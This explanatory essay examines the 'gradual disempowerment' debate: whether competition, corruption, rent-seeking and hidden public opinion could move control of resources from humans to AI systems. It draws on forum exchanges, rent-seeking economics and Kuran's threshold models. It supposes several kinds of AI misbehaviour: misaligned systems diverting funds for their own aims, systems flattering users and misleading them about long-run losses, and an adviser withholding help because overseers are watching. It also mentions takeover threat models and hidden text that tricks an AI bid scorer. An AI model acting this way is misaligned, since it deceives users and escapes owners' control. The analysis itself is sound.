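# Could competition and failed coordination move power from humans to AI systems?

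## What exactly is in dispute?

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that humans could lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments step by step, as AI systems take over work and decisions from people, without any AI system setting out to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most scenarios of AI risk describe a quicker loss, in which one AI system, or several working together, outwits its makers and takes over. A gradual loss needs a different explanation because it involves no plot, and Kulveit and colleagues look for one in the reasons why institutions serve people.

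According to Kulveit and colleagues, states, markets and cultures broadly reward and produce what people want. People bring this about partly on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people, and that dependence steers them whether or not anyone intends it. A government that relies on income tax and conscripts has reason to keep its population healthy and reasonably cooperative. A firm that needs staff has to offer terms they will accept. Kulveit and colleagues call the deliberate steering explicit and the steering by dependence implicit, and they say the implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

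AI could remove the dependence. Once machines do the labour and the thinking more cheaply than people, a state or a firm can neglect people and still prosper, and voters and consumers have less to bargain with. A further claim is that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans ever did. Another is that institutions influence one another. For example, a company that grows rich by automating can lobby against laws that would slow automation down. If enough institutions move in the same direction, humans become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and perhaps unable to feed themselves. The version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, calls the loss effectively irreversible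 and adds that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the pressure with an imaginary hammer factory. The owner likes the staff and would rather keep them, but a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and for less. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must do the same or close. The example explains how workers lose their jobs and bargaining power, but the owner who replaces them with robots still has the factory and whatever it earns. The paper's critics doubt that anyone has explained how this would lead to a world in which no human controls much.

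### The argument over dysfunction

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, among them David Krueger, posted the paper to the online forum LessWrong on 30 January 2025, and a long argument followed in the comments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the failure was plausible if each AI system reliably did what its principal wanted at little extra cost. He argued that people would ask their AI advisers where an arrangement was heading, and that shareholders, board members and officials who learned it would strip them of power would choose a different one out of self-interest.

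A defender of the paper, apparently Krueger himself, thought this gave the world too much credit. He called the world highly dysfunctional, citing corruption, coercion, inequality, coordination failure (parties fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all) and preference falsification (people misstate their preferences in public because of social or political pressure). He expected AI to make all of this worse. He granted that AI might also help fix these problems, but he saw too little incentive to use it that way, especially within a few years. His example was the AI race, in which companies and nations care more about being the ones to build the most powerful systems than about building them carefully.

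Greenblatt replied that things like corruption and coercion do not usually hand power to anything non-human. They are somewhat negative-sum, meaning that the losers lose more than the winners gain. If a thief smashes a 300-dollar window to take a 200-dollar radio, the owner loses 500 dollars and the thief gains 200, but a human still has the radio. Greenblatt asked why such transfers would take resources out of human hands on balance and in the long run. He also asked what in corruption or coercion would stop humans, or successors they appoint, from deciding what computers do.

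The defender replied that these mechanisms do empower non-humans, because bureaucracies and automated decision-making systems benefit from them, and people had to put up with stupid automated systems well before modern AI. He added that this had not been his main claim and that he had offered the list chiefly as a sign of how badly the world functions.

As symptoms, corruption and the other items on the list show only that a world with these habits might be slow to notice or stop some other process that takes resources from humans. They do not identify that process. This defender thought it was competition, in which organisations that wait for their humans to deliberate lose to organisations that do not, and he built a small model of this with two rival teams. His remark about bureaucracies is a stronger claim, that some resources have already left human control, and whether it is true depends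 on what "control" means.

### The terms

Control of resources is the ability to decide how money, land, machines, computing power and armed force get used, regardless of who legally owns them. A pensioner with an index fund owns small parts of several hundred companies but has almost no control over what they do. The human share is the fraction of all resources whose use humans decide, either directly or through agents that carry out what humans want.

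Under the clause about agents, an owner who lets an AI system run the company has kept control if they can still decide what happens to the profits. Greenblatt likewise considers delegation harmless in itself and focuses on who finally spends the proceeds. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks this arrangement will not last. Because supervision is slow and rivals will skip it, he expects owners to let their AI systems gather resources and pursue goals unsupervised, until ownership means very little.

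Waste can leave humans poorer, but it lowers their share of resources only if something non-human already holds resources and wastes a smaller fraction of them than humans do. The human share is *H* / (*H* + *N*), where *H* is the resources that humans control and *N* is the resources that anything else controls. While *N* is zero, the share is 100 per cent, and no amount of theft, bribery or war among humans can change it. Now suppose that humans control 90 units, a non-human party controls 10, and humans waste 40 of their units fighting each other. The human share drops from 90 per cent to 50/60, about 83 per cent, even though the other party only stayed out of the fight.

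Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the human share of the total falls, even though people may be getting richer. If humans go from holding 100 units out of 100 to holding 300 out of 3,000, their wealth triples but their share falls to a tenth. In absolute disempowerment, people's own resources shrink, in the worst case until they cannot secure food or shelter.

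Total human disempowerment is also easy to confuse with power concentration. In the first, no human, however rich or highly placed, has significant control of resources. In the second, a few humans hold most of the power. Someone in the powerless majority may not care much about the difference, and Greenblatt conceded that the typical person should not find his argument reassuring. But the two outcomes have different causes and remedies. Rules that stop a handful of executives from seizing a government would do little about a company that no executive can control.

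Single-single alignment means that one AI system reliably does what one person, or one principal, wants. The alignment tax is what an actor gives up in speed, money or performance to keep its AI systems aligned. A one-time tax leaves the actor behind careless rivals by a fixed amount, but a continuing tax may leave it further behind every year. Greenblatt suspected that much of his disagreement with the paper's defender was about this difference, because he expected that accepting a one-time loss would achieve a good deal.

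### Where the resources can go

For any mechanism in this debate, whether bribery, an arms race or a wave of automation, one can ask who decides how the resources are used afterwards. There are four possible answers.

| Result | Who decides afterwards | Human share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources destroyed | Nobody | Unchanged while humans hold everything | A war flattens a port |
| Resources moved between humans | Other humans | Unchanged, though a few may end up with most | A general seizes an oil field |
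| Resources moved to institutions that no person steers | Procedures and targets that nobody is able to change | Falls | A fund reinvests its profits for ever and no shareholder can stop it |
| Resources moved to AI systems with aims of their own | The AI systems | Falls | A trading system keeps its gains for purposes that no human chose |

One mechanism can have several of these results at once. An arms race uses up steel and labour, gives generals more power relative to civilians, and may let software make some targeting decisions. Only transfers of power to unsteered institutions and to independent AI systems count towards total human disempowerment, and those transfers would have to be nearly complete to bring it about.

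The unsteered institution is the hardest of the four to define. Another defender of the paper argued in the same discussion that chief executives and prime ministers already serve the logic of the institutions they nominally lead, in exchange for some power, money and status. Greenblatt expects nearly the reverse, with identifiable people explicitly controlling organisations and being too savvy to hand them over entirely to an AI system with a mission statement. Both descriptions fit some organisations today. A leader who usually bends to institutional pressure may still be able to refuse when the stakes are high. The paper's case holds only if leaders lose that ability too, as they would in a "production web" of automated firms that nobody can switch off.

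### How much depends on alignment

Suppose first that single-single alignment works and costs little. Humans start out owning the capital, and each has an AI representative that faithfully pursues that person's interests. Because AI labour is cheap, the representative can be very good. Humans can then copy any strategy another AI system might use to gain influence, and so roughly keep their initial share. Researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. If it holds, bribery and coercion only move resources among the human principals, and the likely results are waste and power concentration. Greenblatt granted that this argument could fail in principle, because people pursuing power could do each other so much damage that all humans ended up with next to nothing and something non-human held the rest. But he had not seen a plausible account of how that would happen.

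In a comment on Mowshowitz's review, a co-author of the paper argued that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems in humans' favour. The co-author was not certain, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, which nobody has yet observed.

At the other extreme, suppose that the AI systems have aims of their own. Then there is a non-human party from the start. Every task that humans hand over may add to its holdings, and human quarrels help it, as in the arithmetic above. The critics agree that humans could lose everything in this case, but they ask what the word "gradual" adds to the existing worry about AI takeover. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated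 among humans. He therefore considers the idea a useful way to think about those two risks, but not an important risk in its own right.

Davidson makes a partial exception for AI systems that do not seek power but do not quite serve their users either, a case he finds distinct and worth some thought. The defender who had listed the world's dysfunctions also thought imperfect alignment was the realistic case, because it leaves room to trade safety for performance. He expected trouble even with aligned systems, because checking that a system deserves trust is expensive and a developer who releases one without checking gets ahead.

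Another sceptic in the forum discussion said human control would depend on three conditions. AI systems must be aligned well enough for their makers to prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements. Every powerful society must withhold strong property rights from highly productive AI systems until people have good grounds to trust them. And there must be no war so desperate that the parties would risk destroying humanity to win it. This commenter put the chance that AI systems able to replace humans would scheme against their overseers at perhaps 20 per cent, and agreed that if any condition failed, the feedback loops described in the paper would make it hard to restore.

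Some of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. One reply to Davidson used a common definition, under which an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts among those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. The reply argued that this kind of alignment does not rule out gradual disempowerment. Alignment with what humanity as a whole would want on reflection would rule it out, but that is close to assuming the answer. Greenblatt's argument instead requires systems that answer to particular people, and the defender who described leaders as servants of their institutions doubted that any developer seriously aims at that today. If a system answers to a company instead, its obedience benefits humans only to the extent that they control the company.

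## Do corruption and rent-seeking take resources from humans, or only move them between humans?

In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, the economist Gordon Tullock (2003) recalls how he came to disagree with most economists of the mid-twentieth century, who thought that moving wealth from one person to another left society no poorer because one person's loss was another's gain.

The dispute began over monopoly pricing. When a monopolist raises its price, some buyers stop buying a product that they value at more than it costs to make, and nobody gains from that. Others keep buying, and the extra money they pay goes to the monopolist. Economists counted only the lost purchases as a loss to society. Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves for a dollar each, which is what they cost to make, then raises the price by ten cents and sells 90. The ten lost sales leave buyers worse off by about 50 cents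 in total, while those who still buy pay the bakery nine dollars more.

This method made the losses from monopoly look negligible. Arnold Harberger estimated the loss in the United States in 1929 at 0.07 per cent of national product, and a later estimate for 1954 was 0.01 per cent. Tullock's original article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in a 2008 collection), quotes Robert Mundell's worry that such results would lead someone to conclude that economics had ceased to be important.

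Tullock answered that people spend money to get the nine dollars. He imagined a firm that makes almost no profit because it has competitors, but would make 100 dollars if they all dropped out. If it can force them out for 99 dollars, it will, and its accounts will then show a profit of one dollar. A statistician would see a harmless monopoly, even though the firm had spent 99 dollars on something that produced nothing. Tullock cared most about firms that seek government protection, such as tariffs. He added that victims spend money too. Householders buy locks just as thieves buy crowbars, and consumers may pay for a campaign against a tariff.

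Two journals rejected the article as wrong, and a third because its ideas were supposedly well known. In 1974 Anne Krueger, who had apparently not seen it, published much the same theory. She called it rent-seeking when people use resources to capture existing wealth or privilege instead of producing anything.

How much society loses depends on how the firm spends the 99 dollars. If it hires lawyers to petition for a tariff, the lawyers get the money, but society loses the work they could have done instead. If it bribes a minister, the minister gets the money, and society loses only the effort of arranging the payment. But a post that attracts bribes is worth competing for, and people may spend years trying to get one.

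### A bribe, step by step

Krueger's main example was import limits, which she studied in India and Turkey. A government might, for instance, allow only a small number of refrigerators into a country that makes none, and give one trader the licence to import them.

The shortage pushes up the price. Buyers pay 100 units more for the refrigerators they still buy, and they lose another 20 because some households go without. The trader stands to make the extra 100, so he offers the licensing official 60. Because the deal is illegal, he also pays a go-between 10 to produce false paperwork, which takes 10 units' worth of effort, and the official uses up 5 hiding the money. Overall, the buyers lose 120, the trader gains 30 and the official gains 55. The other 35 is lost to forgone refrigerators, paperwork and concealment, and people still hold all the resources that remain.

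Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, argue that bribery costs an economy much more than taxation does because bribery is illegal and has to be kept secret. A tax office can publish its rates and take payment from anyone, while a corrupt official has to deal with people who will keep quiet, and neither party can go to court if the other breaks the deal. The official may also prefer purchases whose proper price is hard to check, even if the public needs something else.

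Shleifer and Vishny also argue that corruption becomes extremely high when a weak government cannot control its own agencies. A simple example shows one reason. Suppose entrepreneurs have projects worth amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100. If one official controls all the permits and charges everybody the same bribe, he earns the most by charging 50, and half the projects go ahead. Now suppose each project needs permits from two officials who set their bribes separately. Each ignores the income the other loses when his own bribe stops a project, and both settle on about 33. The total is then 67, so only a third of the projects go ahead, and the two officials together collect about 11 per cent less than the single official did. The abandoned projects make up a quarter of the value of all projects with one official, 44 per cent with two, and 83 per cent with ten.

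A bribe can reduce waste if it persuades an inspector to allow a useful factory that a foolish rule would block. But the inspector then has a reason to defend the rule, and so does anyone who has paid for an exemption. A driver who buys a taxi licence at its full market price earns only an ordinary living from it and would lose his savings if the city abolished licences. Economists call this the transitional gains trap, and it helps explain why wasteful privileges outlast the people who first obtained them.

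### How much a fight can use up

In the Tullock contest, the standard model of a struggle over a prize, *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each rival chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending, as in a raffle. No rival gets its money back, whether or not it wins.

Take one rival who spends *x* while the others together spend *Y*. Its expected gain is

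*V* × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

It pays to keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected winnings, which happens when

*V* × *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1.

Since the rivals are equal, they all end up spending the same amount, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Putting this into the condition gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²,

and all *n* rivals together spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Two rivals therefore each spend a quarter of the prize's value, and together they use up resources worth half of it. Five rivals use up 80 per cent of its value and ten use up 90 per cent. The winner still receives the whole prize. Each rival's expected net gain is *V*/*n*², which for ten rivals is one per cent of the prize.

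The share of the prize's value that rivals use up depends on how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. Spending slightly more improves the odds only slightly in some contests but nearly guarantees victory in others. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) models this range by raising each rival's spending to a power, τ, before comparing the amounts. The raffle has τ = 1. As τ rises from 1 to 2, the share used up by two rivals rises from half to all of the prize's value. When τ is 2 or more, rivals gain nothing on average, however many there are.

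In Tullock's tables, the rivals in some contests spend more in total than the prize is worth. Rivals who expected an average loss would do better to stay out. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) treats this overspending as a breakdown of the model. Tullock had noticed the problem and could avoid it only by favouring one rival or restricting entry.

In the raffle, rivals use up the same fraction of the prize whether it is a harbour or a continent. In the version studied in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), each extra unit of effort takes more resources than the last, and the fraction grows with the prize and can pass 100 per cent. If AI makes prizes much bigger, fights over them could therefore waste a larger share of their value. But *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that when a contest is a series of battles and can end after a finite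 number of them, rivals always use up less than the prize's full value. The upper limit on what they use up gets closer to the full value as the minimum number of battles needed to win rises.

Greenblatt said that waste would affect his argument only if it consumed a substantial fraction of all human resources in the long run. In most of these models, the waste cannot exceed the value of what the rivals are fighting over, so a struggle over a tariff worth a thousandth of national income wastes at most about that much. Waste could reach the scale Greenblatt described only if rivals could capture most of what people own, as may be the case in a civil war.

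### Why the rivals do not settle

Suppose two groups fight over 20 units. By the formula, each spends 5, so together they use up 10 and each gains 5 on average. If they had split the 20 units evenly instead, each would have gained 10, so both had good reason to make a deal.

According to the political Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, rivals should agree on efficient policies if bargaining costs nothing, however unequal their power, and then use side payments to divide the benefits. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who studies political institutions, explained why this often fails. A court can enforce a contract between two firms, but no higher authority can enforce a ruler's promises. Suppose the opposition offers a dictator a generous pension if he steps down. Once he leaves, the opposition controls the treasury and has little reason to keep paying. The dictator expects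 this, so he stays and keeps spending money on holding power. His promise to leave investors' property alone is also hard to trust, because he could seize it later.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that gives this explanation some support. Participants reached better outcomes for the group when they had more opportunities to commit, even when one side had more of these opportunities than the other and even when using them meant redistributing political power. But experimenters can enforce participants' commitments, while no one can enforce a dictator's in the same way, so the experiment is better evidence that commitment matters than that political rivals can achieve it.

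Acemoglu's argument gives a reason to doubt that people will stop wasting resources just because they can see the waste. AI advisers who point out a better deal would not solve the problem on their own, because the dictator in the example already knows one exists. But both parties in the argument are human, and one of them still gets the prize when they fail to agree.

### When waste lowers the human share

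In the earlier case, humans hold 90 units and AI-run entities outside human control hold 10. If two human groups fight over 20 units and use up 10 as before, humans are left with 80 of the remaining 90 units, so their share falls from 90 per cent to 88.9 per cent.

The human share of resources changes only if the two sides waste different fractions of their holdings. Humans lose a ninth of theirs here, so the AI-run entities would also have to lose a ninth of theirs, about 1.1 units, for the human share to stay at 90 per cent.

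One fight makes little difference, but repeated fights can add up. If humans lose a ninth of their holdings in every round while the AI-run entities keep their 10 units, humans hold less than half of the total after 19 rounds. This assumes humans produce nothing between fights. In reality they would rebuild, and the outcome would depend on whether their holdings, net of what the fights waste, grew as fast as those of the AI-run entities.

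So far, the AI-run entities have stayed out of the fight, but they could also join it or sell something to the people fighting. The table compares these cases, again with 20 human-owned units at stake. In the third row, an AI-run entity enters as an equal rival, and each of the three rivals spends about 4.4 units. The figures in that row are averages. In the last two rows, the human groups pay 10 units for AI lobbying services that cost the seller 2 units to provide.

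| What happens | Humans afterwards | AI-run entities outside human control | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans hold all 100 units and use up 10 | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| Humans hold 90 and use up 10 while the entities stand aside | 80 | 10 | 88.9% |
| An entity joins the fight as a third rival | 74.4 | 12.2 | 85.9% |
| The entities sell the lobbying services | 80 | 18 | 81.6% |
| A company that humans control sells the services | 88 | 10 | 89.8% |

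The human share falls furthest when the entities sell the services, even though that case destroys only 2 units. The human groups spend 10 units in each of the last two rows, and the difference between 81.6 and 89.8 per cent comes entirely from who controls the seller. The amount of waste can therefore affect the human share much less than where the payments go.

### How AI could become a party to corruption

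Much of lobbying consists of writing letters, briefs and draft amendments. If AI cut the cost of this work to a tenth for everyone, rivals in the raffle model would spend as much money as before and produce ten times as much lobbying. Each rival's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort, so nobody's odds would change. Legislators would have more to read, and the waste would be as large as before. It could grow if lower costs attracted new rivals, because two rivals together spend half the prize's value, while ten spend 90 per cent of it.

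If only one of two rivals gets the cheaper technology, that mainly changes who wins. A rival whose costs are half the other's wins two times out of three, and total spending drops slightly, from 50 to 44 per cent of the prize. This moves power towards the people with the best AI systems. Money that used to pay lobbyists and lawyers also goes to the owners of software and data centres instead. Both changes favour the concentration of power, but humans still hold the proceeds.

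A city might use an AI system to score procurement bids while the bidders use AI systems to write them. A dishonest bidder could pay the employee who sets the scoring rules, or hide text in its bid that tricks the scoring system into giving it a high mark. The city would overpay and the bidder's owners would collect the difference, so the fraud would have the same kind of beneficiary as the refrigerator licence.

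AI agents that handle money could take the place of human accomplices in corruption. A corrupt treasurer might need a clerk to approve false invoices and an accountant to hide them, and either could refuse, demand a cut or go to the police. AI agents that reliably obeyed the treasurer would do none of these things. Part of the cost that Shleifer and Vishny attribute to secrecy comes from depending on accomplices, so obedient agents could make corruption cheaper and let one person keep more of the takings. In this case, single-single alignment would make corruption worse while ensuring that a human gets the money.

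An AI agent with its own aims might skim money from the invoices for itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and such a system could keep what it took. Corruption would make the theft easier to hide, since everyone in a bribery scheme is already trying to conceal where the money goes. But the system would need an account that no person could freeze and sellers willing to deal with it. The theft would also depend on the system being misaligned, and the sceptics already accept that misalignment could cause humans to lose control.

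A count of AI-written lobbying letters, or of frauds that criminals commit with AI tools, would therefore be weak evidence about the human share on its own, because both could rise tenfold while every dollar went to a person. A payment traced to an AI-run business would be stronger evidence if the human owners could not withdraw the money or shut the business down. So would an AI agent that diverted funds, kept them from its owner and spent them on something no person had asked for.

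Corruption might also matter because of the laws it buys. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that have grown rich by automating to lobby. Such a company might pay for a law that lets software sign contracts without a human's approval, or lets an AI-run fund operate without a human trustee. The payment would move money between people, but the law could later allow resources to pass out of human hands.

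Greenblatt's appeal to self-interest counts against part of this. Owners have strong reason to lobby for laws that weaken workers or regulators, but little reason to lobby for laws that would stop them from controlling their own companies. They might still weaken their own control by accident. Each company gains from lighter supervision of its own AI systems, but everyone shares the risk that those systems become hard to control, so no single company would spend much to prevent it. Once investors had paid for businesses that relied on the looser rules, the transitional gains trap would make the rules difficult to reverse. This route from corruption to disempowerment is more plausible than one in which bribes go directly to AI systems, but it works only if the owners who lobbied for the rules later lose control of the systems those rules allowed them to build.

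## Could people go along in public with a handover that they privately oppose?

A rule that lets AI systems act without human approval might last even if most people dislike it, as long as each of them keeps quiet. The defender who called the world highly dysfunctional listed this habit, known as preference falsification, alongside corruption and coercion. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used it to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including the people who lead them.

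In September 1977 a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability, and 16 months later the Shah went into exile. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from abroad, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran argues that the revolution came as a surprise because many Iranians who wanted change hid this from one another as well as from the police.

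### When a person speaks out

Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. A public preference is the one they express in front of others, and in choosing it they weigh reputation against integrity. Supporting a side brings them friends, favours and safety, and brings more as that side grows, but pretending makes them uncomfortable. Whether they want the government to fall hardly affects the choice, because one person's stance has almost no effect on the outcome.

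Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that siding with a group in public is worth 10 points multiplied by that group's share of the population, and that being honest is worth another 6 points. If a share *S* of the population openly opposes the government, someone who privately opposes it gets 10*S* + 6 points from speaking out and 10(1 − *S*) from pretending to support it. Speaking out becomes the better choice when

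10*S* + 6 > 10(1 − *S*),

or when *S* is above 20 per cent. That is the person's threshold. If honesty were worth 8 points, the threshold would be 10 per cent. A sincere supporter of the government who values honesty at 6 points would change sides only once open opposition passed 80 per cent. Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds to describe riots, in which joining becomes safer as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one person.

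Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, which makes 10 per cent, and nobody follows because the next two people need 20. If one of those two had a threshold of 10 instead, that person would join and bring the protest to 20 per cent. The other would then join, making 30 per cent, and the protest would keep growing until nine people were taking part. The tenth would stay at home, because 90 per cent is still below his threshold.

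Before the protest began, an observer could not have told the two groups apart. A false rumour could also have made the protest spread in the first group. If its members had believed that two people were protesting, both people with a threshold of 20 would have joined, and the protest would again have reached nine people. Kuran measures a society's revolutionary potential as the possible growth in open opposition minus the jump in expected opposition needed to start it. For the first group, that is roughly 80 percentage points minus 10, or 70.

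More anger does not necessarily lead to protest. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population completely opposes the government in private, but nobody speaks out because each person expects to be alone. He also cites Snyder and Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

*Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books, including Kuran's later work, points out limits of threshold models. The models allow only support and opposition, although most people are noncommittal about most issues. They also leave out momentum and assume everyone responds to the same total, when people respond mainly to those around them. The theory is also hard to apply without some measure of what people privately think, because silence looks the same whether they are afraid or content.

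### Measuring hidden opinion

One such measure comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands have had a large say in whether their wives work. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh. They asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then asked him to guess how many others in his session had said yes. About 87 per cent said yes, but roughly three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

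The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure and offered everyone a job-matching service for their wives. Of the men who heard the figure, 32 per cent signed up, compared with 23 per cent of those who did not. A few months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6 per cent of the other men's wives. Learning what other men thought was enough to change what some of the men did, even though nobody had tried to change their own opinions of women's work.

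People who fear the authorities may not answer honestly even when asked in private. A list experiment gives them more privacy. Researchers show one group several harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, but no individual has revealed a view on it. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) used this method in China, in *Self-censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*. Their estimates of support for the regime were about 25 percentage points lower than the answers to direct questions. Some of that gap could be error, since respondents who rush may miscount, but carelessness alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

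People can also misjudge opinion in a democracy. *Power Lies Trembling* quotes figures that Kuran took from a 1970s study, in which 18 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation but 47 per cent believed that most white Americans did. The figures show how a policy could appear to have far more support than it really had, though not how many respondents had been lying about their own views.

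### Hidden doubts about AI

Suppose a company's ten directors are deciding whether to let an AI system set budgets, hire staff and sign contracts without anyone's approval, and seven of them privately think it is a mistake. *Power Lies Trembling* describes how coup plotters can manage a meeting like this. A few people start by speaking confidently in favour, and then someone asks whether anybody objects. Nobody wants to object first, so the silence looks like agreement. A director who complains the next day is opposing a decision that everyone now considers settled.

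Monitoring would make it riskier to object. If managers used AI to read staff messages and denied promotions to sceptics, employees would have more to gain by appearing to approve. In the earlier arithmetic, if the value of siding with the authorities rises from 10 points to 15, still multiplied by their share of support, an opponent's threshold rises from 20 per cent to 36. Rulers could use surveillance on a whole population in the same way.

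But support of this kind can disappear quickly. An anonymous vote would show that seven of the directors had doubts before anyone had to speak. If people trusted their AI advisers, each member of the original group of ten could privately tell an adviser how many others would have to object before they would object too. The advisers could then identify nine people whose conditions could all be met together and announce their objections at once, whereas an open protest with the same thresholds would have stopped at one person.

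People would use such advisers only if they were sure the advisers would not report them. One defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined an AI system that recognises that its user is losing power and that only massive government reform would help. Because government-aligned overseers are watching it, the system refuses to say how to bring about that reform and offers mental health advice instead. An adviser that answers to an employer or a state could make people even more reluctant to speak out, since employees who confided in it would be identifying themselves to the people they feared.

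People would also have to voice their objections while doing so could still have an effect. Kuran assumes that power follows publicly expressed opinion, weighted by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. In his model, a government falls because the people it relies on stop supporting it. If a government relied on machines instead, nine in ten people might object openly without changing anything.

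Much of the public's unease about AI is already visible. Pew Research Center (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. A majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Neither result measures how many would oppose letting AI run a company or a ministry, and people risk nothing by expressing concern to a pollster. They are more likely to hide their doubts inside organisations that are adopting AI, where they might lose their jobs for objecting publicly. An open letter, such as the one that employees of AI companies published in 2026, can show colleagues that they are not alone.

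### When people stop objecting

An anonymous poll can find only objections that people still have. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* explains that private opinion eventually turns against ideas that are unwelcome in public. People who have never heard anyone argue that women should have the same education as men may never think of it. Similarly, people who grow up without hearing anyone criticise AI-run courts may have no objections to hide.

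The defender who listed preference falsification among the world's dysfunctions expected competition to produce sincere support for a handover. He thought that ideologies welcoming arms races and AI takeover were already emerging, and that they would spread because they approve of giving AI systems power quickly, which helps an organisation beat its rivals.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a sceptic, builds the strongest version of the argument he can to see whether it convinces him. He agrees that AI would remove one old limit on culture. A society whose beliefs stopped its people from working, or led them to kill themselves, used to lose ground to others. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt such beliefs and still have a thriving economy.

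In his story, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival powers, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their systems for customers. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned and spend part of what they produce on things no human values. People use them anyway because doing so puts them ahead of others.

For example, suppose two firms control 50 units each and AI systems control nothing. One firm adopts an AI system that raises the firm's holdings to 60 units and uses another 60 for the system's own purposes. The firm has overtaken its rival, but the human share has fallen from 100 per cent to 110 units out of 170, or about 65 per cent. If the rival adopts the same kind of system with the same result, both firms are richer than when they started, with 60 units each, but the AI systems have 120 and the human share is down to half.

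In Davidson's story, people then adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable. Some decide that an AI system has as much right as anyone to pursue what it likes, even if that means making paperclips. Some become successionists, who think AI should take over from humanity, and others say they do not care what happens in 20 years. Most do not want to hear that humanity is losing its future, so they choose AI systems that play down the loss. These systems are accurate about things users can check but misleading about the long run.

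Companies have little reason to correct this, since customers like flattery and research into the losses would make the companies look bad. A minority still uses truthful AI, but everyone else treats its warnings as personal attacks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that keep more than 99 per cent of what they produce. Even then, the people in charge might not stop it, because there are hundreds of them and they distrust one another. They are also not going to die, so they have less selfish reason to act than in most disasters.

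Davidson also considers a version of the story in which the alignment problem is solved. Developers know how to build truthful AI but choose not to sell it. They may also refuse to admit this to themselves, so even their owners and employees never get an honest warning. A few people who insisted on truthful AI could protect their own wealth, but if they held less than 1 per cent of the total, they could be outvoted on what to do with the rest.

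A participant in the forum discussion made a similar argument. If someone would rather not question a cherished belief, an AI system that leaves the belief alone is doing what that person wants, so by some definitions it is aligned, even if the person ends up ruined. Another participant answered that people who listened to good advice would keep their influence. If only 1 per cent of humans listened, human control of the future might shrink by a factor of 100. That would be an enormous loss, but some humans would still have power.

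### Would people copy those who do well?

Davidson's main reply to the cultural argument is that people notice who is flourishing. Someone whose AI companion keeps them awake all night will be visibly worse off and lose status. People who choose better products will gain status, and others, including later generations, will copy them. Humans will decide what sells as long as they have most of the money, even if AI systems produce most of the culture.

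A commenter on Davidson's post thought that this treated people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He cited anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence, and that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture.

Another commenter compared the future with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire although he was hostile to the aristocracy. The courtiers would probably have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them, but there was none. AI could make witty content easy to produce. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1 per cent of all content, theirs might be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose it if they found its message more appealing. But AI could also produce the witty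 flattery that the courtiers lacked, and in Davidson's story people find the flattering message more appealing.

Imitating successful neighbours should protect people well against products that visibly harm their users, but less well when the user gains and everyone shares the loss. In the example of the two firms, the firm that went from 50 units to 60 looks like the one to copy, but copying it brings the human share down to half. To avoid this, people would have to see the total as well as their neighbour's success, and in Davidson's story they have chosen AI systems that hide the total.

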